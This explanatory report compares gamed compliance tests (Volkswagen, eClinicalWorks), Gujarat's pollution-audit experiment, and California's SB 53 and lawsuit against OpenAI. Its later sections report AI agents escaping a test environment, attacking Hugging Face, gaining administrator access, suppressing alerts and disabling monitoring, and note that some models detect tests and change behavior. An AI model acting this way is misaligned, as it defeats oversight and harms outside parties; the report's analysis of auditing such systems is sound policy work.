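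That variation also makes the measurements less precise, so the EU let cars exceed the laboratory limit on the road. At first they could emit 2.1 times the limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometer. The EU cut this to 1.43 times for new models from 2020, and later to 1.1 times. The test also counts only within certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a carmaker can still tune its engines to run cleaner inside those ranges than outside them.

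The gap shrank sharply. Road measurements of diesel cars approved under the new rules have typically found emissions near or below the 80-milligram limit in ordinary driving. The on-road test probably explains much of the improvement, but the scandal, public pressure and better exhaust treatment came in the same years, and no similar group of European cars was exempt from the rule to allow a comparison.

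Carbon dioxide is a partial comparison, because the same carmakers' official figures for it still come from a laboratory test. A more realistic test replaced the old one in 2017 and at first narrowed the gap between official and real-world emissions. But the ICCT found in 2024 that for cars with combustion engines in Germany, the gap had widened again, from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. Driving habits also affect fuel use, so not all of this is gaming, but it suggests that updating a laboratory test brings less lasting improvement than measuring on the road.

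Europe also began checking cars after approval. Since September 2020, national authorities have had to test a minimum number of vehicles already on the market, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

### Two kinds of cheating

| | eClinicalWorks (alleged) | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| What the company knew beforehand | The 16 drugs in the script | The speed schedule and laboratory conditions |
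| What the software did | Supplied the required codes for those drugs only | Used full emission controls only during a test |
| Who noticed a problem in real use | A technician installing the software | University engineers driving the cars |
| From approval to the main settlement | About 4 years | About 8 years |

The two deceptions need different remedies. eClinicalWorks's software contained answers for the sixteen drugs in the test and didn't need to detect that it was being tested, so a request for a seventeenth drug would have exposed it. Volkswagen's software detected test conditions and changed its behavior, so a regulator had to change or disguise those conditions to catch it.

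### Making a test harder to game

The cheapest improvement is to keep the content secret and change it each time. Suppose a program handles a share *f* of all drugs correctly, and the tester picks *k* drugs at random. The chance that it passes is

f^k

A program that handles only 16 of many thousands of drugs would almost certainly fail on the first drug chosen at random. A program that handled 90% of drugs would have a 19% chance of passing a test of 16. One that handled 99% would pass 85% of the time, and the tester would need about 300 drugs to have a 95% chance of catching a fault. Testing that many would be tedious by hand but easy to automate.

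Unannounced tests have worked on cars. In September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers that it would add driving tests without disclosing them in advance. The extra tests helped it find undisclosed software in about 104,000 Fiat Chrysler diesel vehicles, and the company agreed in 2019 to pay roughly $800 million. A regulator can publish the standard, such as every drug code or all normal driving, and keep only the sample secret, so that honest firms can still prepare.

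If a system can detect that it is being tested, as some AI models can, keeping the questions secret is not enough, and the tester has to observe ordinary use. For records software, a regulator could sample real prescriptions and check whether each has the right code. This would have exposed eClinicalWorks however its software performed in the laboratory. These checks come after release, so they can't prevent the first harm, but a regulator can run them within weeks.

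American certification of health records software has partly moved away from upfront testing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, the edition of the standards at issue in the second eClinicalWorks case replaced formal testing with the developer's own declaration for certain requirements. A false declaration can still bring a penalty later.

Reviewers with access to the code can find a trick before anyone is harmed. A reviewer would have understood immediately on seeing 16 typed-in drug codes where a database lookup should be. Volkswagen's code was harder to interpret, partly because its programmers had labeled the test-recognition function as if it concerned engine noise. Once Contag and colleagues knew what to look for, they automated the search, checked about 900 versions of engine software, and found a possible defeat device in more than 400.

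A code review is useful only if the reviewer sees the version that customers get. NextGen's add-on existed only for its test, and Practice Fusion disabled a feature after passing the test. A regulator can require the developer to deposit a copy of the tested version, then compare it with copies taken from customers. Cloud software and AI models can change daily, so the regulator would also need a record of updates and the power to retest after important ones.

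Access to the code reveals less about an AI model than about conventional software, because the fault may not lie in any one line. The training data and the rewards the developer used would be more informative. Even good access helps little if the auditor would rather not find a problem, a particular risk when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor.

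## Pollution audits in Gujarat: who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories that could pollute heavily had to get an environmental audit every year, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomized experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, in which some factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

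### The audits that factories bought

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996, after government inspections seemed to have failed. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate, and the regulator could void the auditor's reports on other factories.

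Audit prices suggested that the rules weren't working. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors must often have made up readings.

The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of factories, and between three-quarters of the limit and the full limit at 73%. The engineers found only 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit.

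The engineers' readings did not cluster under the limit as the auditors' did. They would have if the clustering had an innocent cause, such as factories cleaning up just enough to comply. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one.

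In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, so the factory could no longer choose a lenient one or replace one who reported bad news.

The auditor's fee came from a central pool that the researchers had raised. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit, and in the first year it did not depend on what the auditor reported.

Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits without warning, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the engineers would repeat. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who made 15 visits had about a 96% chance of having at least one repeated.

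In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they took the gap between the auditor's reading and the engineers', divided it by how much readings of that pollutant usually vary, and averaged the results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

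| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

Some false reporting continued in the new system, since auditors still put far more factories just under the particle limit than the engineers did. But the fifteen audit firms that worked in both systems in 2010 reported more violations at factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from more honest people signing up.

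### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, which dropped by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by a research network based at MIT, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants combined.

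The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the factories that cleaned up had started far above those limits. Biochemical oxygen demand, one measure of water pollution, averaged 191 milligrams per liter at factories whose wastewater got no further treatment, and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would lower that average to about 130, still more than four times the limit.

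A few extremely dirty factories in the old system also account for part of the estimated effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell by almost half, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

The dirtiest factories probably responded because they faced the harshest penalties. When the regulator found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's electricity. For pollution up to one and a half times the limit, the figure was under 10%. The new audits therefore worked together with these penalties, because the regulator could use them to identify which factories to punish. The same penalties had applied under the old system, but false reports had hidden many violations.

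### Which part did the work

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and some would probably be useless alone. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would get more work even if the auditors were paid from a pool. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

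There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, the bonus for accuracy and the checks by engineers. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump in the old system. That suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at factories in the old system soon after engineers checked one of their other clients, which suggests that the checks mattered too.

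A government that copies only one part of the reform therefore can't expect the same result. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software that gives officials and auditors no say in who audits which factory. Factories pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL. Its account includes no measured results for the statewide version.

India's national Environment Audit Rules, which took effect in August 2025, also provide for assigning auditors at random. They bar auditors with personal, financial or professional links to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees, so that the audited company does not pay its auditor directly.

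### Twice as many inspections

The regulator also sends its own inspectors to factories. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat over the same period, which doubled the rate of these inspections at randomly chosen factories. These factories complied only slightly more often than the rest.

The likely reason is that the researchers also required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. When officials chose which factories to inspect, they concentrated on the ones they suspected most. Half of the factories got less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, so the regulator had less to punish.

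In a simulation based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. Officials were still far from expert at choosing, because they had poor information about pollution. Better audits could supply some of the information they lacked.

Random checks did seem to help in the audit experiment, where engineers checked the auditors. Almost every auditor had false readings to hide under the old system, so a random check was likely to find one. A regulator probably still needs some random inspections of factories, because a factory might escape targeted ones by reporting low pollution.

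### What independence costs

The audit fee almost doubled under the new system, from about 24,000 to 45,000 rupees, mainly because auditors now had to do the work. Duflo and colleagues estimated the total cost, including repeat measurements and equipment to reduce pollution, at about $1,300 per factory. They estimated the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300 per factory. They called these numbers tentative because they had to assume how much harm each unit of pollution does and counted only equipment in the factories' costs.

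A new auditor may also know less about where to look than one who has worked with the company for years. That matters little for a day of pollution sampling but a great deal for an audit of a large company's accounts. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex cases a regulator might assign an auditor for several years instead of one.

### Can reputation keep auditors honest?

If everyone knows an auditor is lenient, its reports may become worthless, so a company with nothing to hide might pay more for a strict auditor. This is the best argument for letting companies choose their auditors, and some evidence from Gujarat supports it.

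Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, compared 17 auditors whom factories had chosen under the old system. On average, fifteen reported less pollution than the engineers found, though the gap was statistically significant for only seven. The others were close to accurate. The more accurate auditors seemed to earn more from both audits and consulting, but with so few auditors the estimates are imprecise.

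Factories with more accurate auditors were also penalized less often. A factory whose auditor ranked at the 75th percentile for accuracy was about five percentage points less likely to suffer a costly penalty in a year than one whose auditor ranked at the 25th. The average risk was 23%. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much pollution the regulator had previously found at each factory. They think cleaner factories hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they would comply, while dirtier ones settled for lenient auditors.

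Reputation therefore kept a few auditors honest but didn't make the system reliable, because the factories that most needed a strict audit were the least likely to pay for one. The same could happen with AI if careful developers hire strict auditors and careless developers hire lenient ones.

Consulting work adds to the conflict of interest, because an auditor who hopes to sell advice has another reason not to upset the client. In 2010, 44% of factories in the old system hired an environmental consultant, often one who also did audits, and on average they paid more for the consulting than for an audit.

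### What AI researchers have taken from this

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the Gujarat audit experiment and studies from other industries to propose how AI audits should work. Car owners who can choose their emissions tester favor lenient ones, and testing stations that can sell drivers other services pass more cars that should fail. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. Evidence on forcing companies to change auditors regularly is more mixed, because a new auditor has weaker ties to the client but also knows less about it.

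Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. They also want an oversight board that can set standards for auditors and discipline them. Such arrangements are rare. Raji and colleagues surveyed ten American schemes for third-party audits. Government staff did the audits in four, and in the other six the audited company chose and paid a private auditor. None of the ten used private auditors chosen by a regulator, the arrangement tested in Gujarat.

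Early audits of AI hiring tools had the same problem. The vendor HireVue commissioned its own audit, controlled its scope and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the report. Another vendor, Pymetrics, helped decide what questions its auditors would ask.

Companies still pay for most outside audits of their own algorithms, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). The paper proposes grading auditors by their independence, with self-review at the bottom. The top grade goes to auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the company and have an enforceable right of access.

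The same paper raises a problem that Gujarat's auditors did not have. If an AI system does the auditing and runs on the same underlying model as the system it audits, the two may have the same blind spots. Suppose each misses a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. Paying the auditor from a central pool would not reduce that correlation.

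Conflicts of interest in AI also go beyond the audit fee, because many of the experts who could audit a leading developer own shares in one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. It also calls for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and for limits on selling other services. These precautions are sensible, but Gujarat's old system also had certificates, rotation and penalties for auditors, and they did not stop false reporting while factories chose and paid their auditors. This matters for Illinois, whose law provides for annual audits of frontier developers.

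The whole Gujarat system would be difficult to copy for frontier AI because random assignment needs enough interchangeable auditors. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and far fewer organizations can examine frontier models. A regulator might still choose the auditor from among them, or assign one for several years and have a second team repeat part of its work.

Checking an auditor's results is also easier for pollution, because two engineers with the same equipment can measure the same pipe. A second team could rerun an AI auditor's tests on the same version of the model. This would expose invented or selectively reported results, but not a model that detects the tests and changes its behavior. Gujarat had a milder version of this problem, since factories knew the audit dates in advance and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. The engineers' unannounced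 visits made this riskier.

Auditors also need access that the company can't withdraw. Gujarat's auditors could take samples at the factory, but outsiders who study AI systems often work without permission. Raji and colleagues describe how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising system, and how Instagram threatened a German research group with legal action. A company that can cut off access has some of the power over an auditor that Gujarat's factories had when they paid their auditors.

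## California's frontier AI law and the state's case against OpenAI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check them. The law relies on publication, employees who speak up and the threat of a penalty. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, alleging lax safeguards and misleading safety promises. The cover of the complaint cites two older laws, not SB 53.

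### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

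A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a mass-casualty weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The framework must cover ten topics, including outside evaluation and cybersecurity, but the company decides what to promise on each and must then keep those promises.

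With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Most developers put this in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Normally every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from models it uses internally.

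SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether a large developer follows its own framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The False Claims Act may not reach a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe but never tested it. Under SB 53, that developer's statements would also have to be reasonable, so it has less to gain by not testing.

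Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full text for five years. A similar rule would have helped investigators of the records vendor NextGen, which had not kept the add-on it allegedly used to pass its test.

The ban is also limited to catastrophic risk, so a company that exaggerates how accurately its model reads medical charts doesn't violate it.

### Which incidents a developer must report

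A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, or a catastrophe of the kind defined above. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such deception.

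These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell from official records whether developers have reported many incidents or none.

### A penalty of up to $1 million

The bill's sponsors weakened it in a compromise with opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and replaced public risk assessments of internal models with confidential summaries.

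Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The Act's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty. The California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) still limited the penalty to $1 million.

For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer with $10 billion in quarterly revenue, a round figure for an industry leader, takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

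Suppose that developer could skip a promised risk assessment and release a model one week sooner. Its revenue is about $770 million a week. If the new model accounts for 1% of that, the extra week brings in nearly $8 million. A $1 million penalty would not make it worth waiting, even if the penalty were certain and immediate. The example exaggerates the gain somewhat, since a delay would only postpone some sales, and it leaves out the damage a public lawsuit could do. But the fine alone is clearly too small to deter a leading developer from a profitable shortcut, whatever the chance of detection.

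### Whistleblowers without a reward

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who alleges retaliation only has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and generally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

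Other employees, such as a salesperson who notices that a brochure contradicts the safety tests, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Whistleblowers get no share of the penalty, and a share would be worth little at the current limit. In Leder-Luis's model, a suit that costs a whistleblower $1 million is typically worth bringing only if it can recover about $14 million. To reach that amount, the state would have to win the maximum penalty for 14 separate violations, compared with two under the earlier $10 million limit.

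The Act still gives a worried safety researcher more protection than none, and some people will report out of conscience, without a reward.

### The missing risk tiers

The first public accusation under the new law came quickly, in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI disputed the allegation.

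A more easily checked accusation followed in September. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, committing to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk: cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each rating, or "tier", comes with its own safeguards. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, looked for these ratings in the system cards of three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in early September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group found none.

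OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices meet specific legal requirements. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level under those older rules, so it can't fairly be accused of hiding that risk.

That defense is plausible for cyberattacks, where a court might accept one rating in place of the other. It is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of it. OpenAI may have assessed that risk without publishing the result, or it may never have assessed it. The system cards don't show which, and SB 53 gives no outside body a routine right to find out.

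The maximum fine is also uncertain, because the Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. Three releases might count as three violations, for a maximum of $3 million. If each missing category counted separately, there would be twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million.

Penalizing a company for breaking its own promises could encourage other companies to promise less. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". SB 53 limits this a little by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a developer could avoid the problem by writing a vague framework from the start.

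The accusation shows one advantage of compulsory publication. The Midas Project could make its case within days of Astra's release using only the framework and the system cards, without an insider, a subpoena or access to the models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the research environment that was supposed to contain them, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later.

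| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | SB 53 takes effect |
| February | A watchdog group accuses OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex |
| May | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
| June | OpenAI releases a preview of GPT-5.6 |
| July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6; its agents attack Hugging Face; it announces the attack on July 21 |
| August 21 | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 to models in training |
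| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra; the state announces an investigation |
| September 14 | *Fortune* reports the Midas Project's findings |
| September 30 | The state serves a subpoena |
| November 16 | The state sues |

The attack triggered no disclosure duty under SB 53, according to a Politico report summarized by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's definitions partly explain this, since nobody is known to have died or been injured and the agents were taking part in an evaluation. One could argue that the agents deceptively subverted OpenAI's controls in a way that revealed a greater catastrophic risk, but the state would have to prove both the deception and the greater risk.

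OpenAI announced the attack itself. That is only modest evidence of openness, because Hugging Face already knew and could have gone public.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, presents the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks while the government checks companies' claims. It also concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and the Hugging Face attack supports that conclusion. The Act itself seems to provide little verification, since it gives the state reports to read but no power to test a model.

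### What the state alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco on November 16.

The suit rests on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to stop conduct that endangers the community, whether or not anyone lied about it. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the risky practices (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He is also seeking civil penalties (Holtzclaw, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face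 Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026).

Only part of the case concerns misreporting. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, the state says, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The state also alleges that OpenAI's descriptions of its monitoring and secure test environments were misleading and that the company broke its own internal policies.

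In the rest of its case, the state alleges that OpenAI created danger by training and testing without safeguards that it builds into its public products, and by continuing to test despite evidence that its containment was too weak. If a court accepts that argument, OpenAI could lose even if the court finds its safety promises accurate.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company cites the technical and independent reports it has published on the attack and its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

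The older law may expose OpenAI to larger penalties than SB 53 does. Its maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, so it takes 400 violations to reach $1 million, but courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting about 275,000 violations of this law and a related one at $1,250 each. An appeals court later reduced the penalty to $302 million. A safety promise on a website with millions of visitors could count as a very large number of violations, though the state would have to persuade a judge to count that way.

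Unlike SB 53's penalty clause, the Unfair Competition Law also lets private parties sue if they have lost money or property. On November 12, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under this provision, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court order, not damages or a reward.

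### Faster than Medicare fraud, slower than new models

California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company's announcement. In the Kaiser case, the government took almost eight years to announce that it would join the first whistleblower's suit. California could move quickly partly because the victim noticed the attack and the company admitted it. A misleading safety test that harmed nobody would probably take much longer to discover.

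Even so, AI development is faster than enforcement. OpenAI released a major model every month or two last summer, and GPT-6 Astra came out between the attack and the suit. In the seven months after the first accusation under SB 53, the company released at least three more major models.

A penalty could also come years after the state sues. The case against Johnson & Johnson took nearly four years to reach the judge's decision, and the appeal took two more. If OpenAI releases a model every month or two, it could release 24 to 48 in four years, so a penalty would concern models that few people still used. An order to change testing practices could take effect sooner, because a court can impose one before trial if the state shows an urgent need.

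### What changed OpenAI's behavior

OpenAI made most of its known changes before the state sued, and several before the state announced an investigation. In August it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and on access to model weights, and more computing power for monitoring models' reasoning. It paused some training that month, and did so again in late September after a research model gained limited internet access. On August 21 it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation.

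OpenAI had not yet been penalized for the attack, but fear of a penalty could still have influenced it. Its lawyers must have expected lawsuits from the day Hugging Face called. California Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some leverage over the company, because he had approved its 2025 restructuring on condition that it made binding security commitments. His office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks.

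However, the general threat of a lawsuit existed before July and didn't prevent the attack. The Unfair Competition Law is decades old, SB 53 had been in force for six months, and Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, as Barmann (2026) points out in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. If the threat had an effect, it seems to have come mainly after a specific event made a suit likely.

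The attack itself is the simplest explanation for the new containment rules. According to the state, swarms of experimental agents had also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. A company has good reason to stop that even without a law. Business customers that give OpenAI confidential data would also want proof that its agents were under control.

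This makes the episode a poor guide to misreporting for profit. Kaiser allegedly earned about $1 billion from added diagnoses, so correcting them cost it money. OpenAI gained nothing from losing control of its agents, though it may have saved time and money by testing with weak safeguards. Its quick response shows that a developer will fix a failure that hurts the developer too, but is little evidence of whether it would correct a flattering safety report that helped sell its product.

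OpenAI may have asked for a stronger law because it thinks the rule is needed and because a legal duty would also bind competitors that might otherwise skip the expense. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. The request was fairly narrow. OpenAI wanted developers to watch for incidents in which a model could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the one on OpenAI's own systems.

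The state's investigation had a clearer effect on what OpenAI disclosed. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still accuses OpenAI of stonewalling because the company answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The legal threat therefore led OpenAI to disclose a figure it hadn't reported voluntarily, but perhaps also made it more guarded about the details.

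Disclosing problems can also hurt a company. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later on how more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that sees its reports used this way may publish less. SB 53 tries to prevent that by requiring some reports, but under its definition of an incident, developers can decide whether to report many failures.

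Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these motives, because all of them were reasons to tighten containment at the same time. Internal emails might show what worried managers, and the state may obtain some of them if the case continues. The missing risk tiers are a clearer test of SB 53's effect. No accident forced OpenAI to publish those ratings, so if it began publishing them after the Midas Project's complaint, the likely reason would be the law or the bad publicity.

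### When the customer is the federal government

A developer that sells to federal agencies can also be liable under the False Claims Act for false statements about its system.

No well-known case has yet applied the Act to an AI developer's safety claims, but the Justice Department has used it against contractors accused of misstating their cybersecurity. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with security rules in its contracts. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in 2025 to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with software vulnerabilities and falsely claimed that the software met security standards. Neither company admitted liability. The department maintained that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken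 into the machines.

A developer that falsely told an agency it had tested a model for loss of control could be liable even if the model never misbehaved. The government would still have to prove knowledge and materiality, though materiality would be easier to prove if the contract required the test.

The damages depend on the contract. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. If a false safety claim reduced the value of a $200 million contract by 5%, triple damages would be $30 million, or 30 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. But in August 2025 OpenAI agreed to sell ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. If the government's loss is only the price it paid, triple damages would be $3 per agency, plus the Act's penalty for each false claim.

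Insiders who expose false statements made in federal sales can also earn a reward, which California's law does not offer. Brian Markus, Aerojet's former head of cybersecurity, received $2.61 million nearly seven years after he sued in 2015. An AI safety researcher with the same kind of evidence might earn millions too, but only if the false statement went to a federal buyer and did not just appear in a system card.

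A bill in Congress would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, though it too offers no reward. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its labor committee. As introduced, it would bar retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public, with reinstatement and double back pay as remedies. It would also cover contractors, whom California left out. That could matter a good deal because outside evaluators and temporary staff do some of the safety testing and may be the first to see that a published result is wrong.

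## Illinois's annual audits and Europe's power to test models

California's legislators removed the independent audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Illinois has since made such audits compulsory, and European Union regulators have gained the power to test AI models themselves. But neither law requires a developer to pass a check before releasing a model. Illinois requires an audit every year, while EU regulators test a model only if they decide they need to.

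### What the Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden. Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until January 2028, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out.

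The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to large frontier developers, which it defines as California does. A company that later becomes one has 90 days before the requirement applies.

Each year, developers must hire a third party to audit their compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10, which closely follows California's law, requires developers to publish a safety plan and keep to it, publish risk summaries with new models, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

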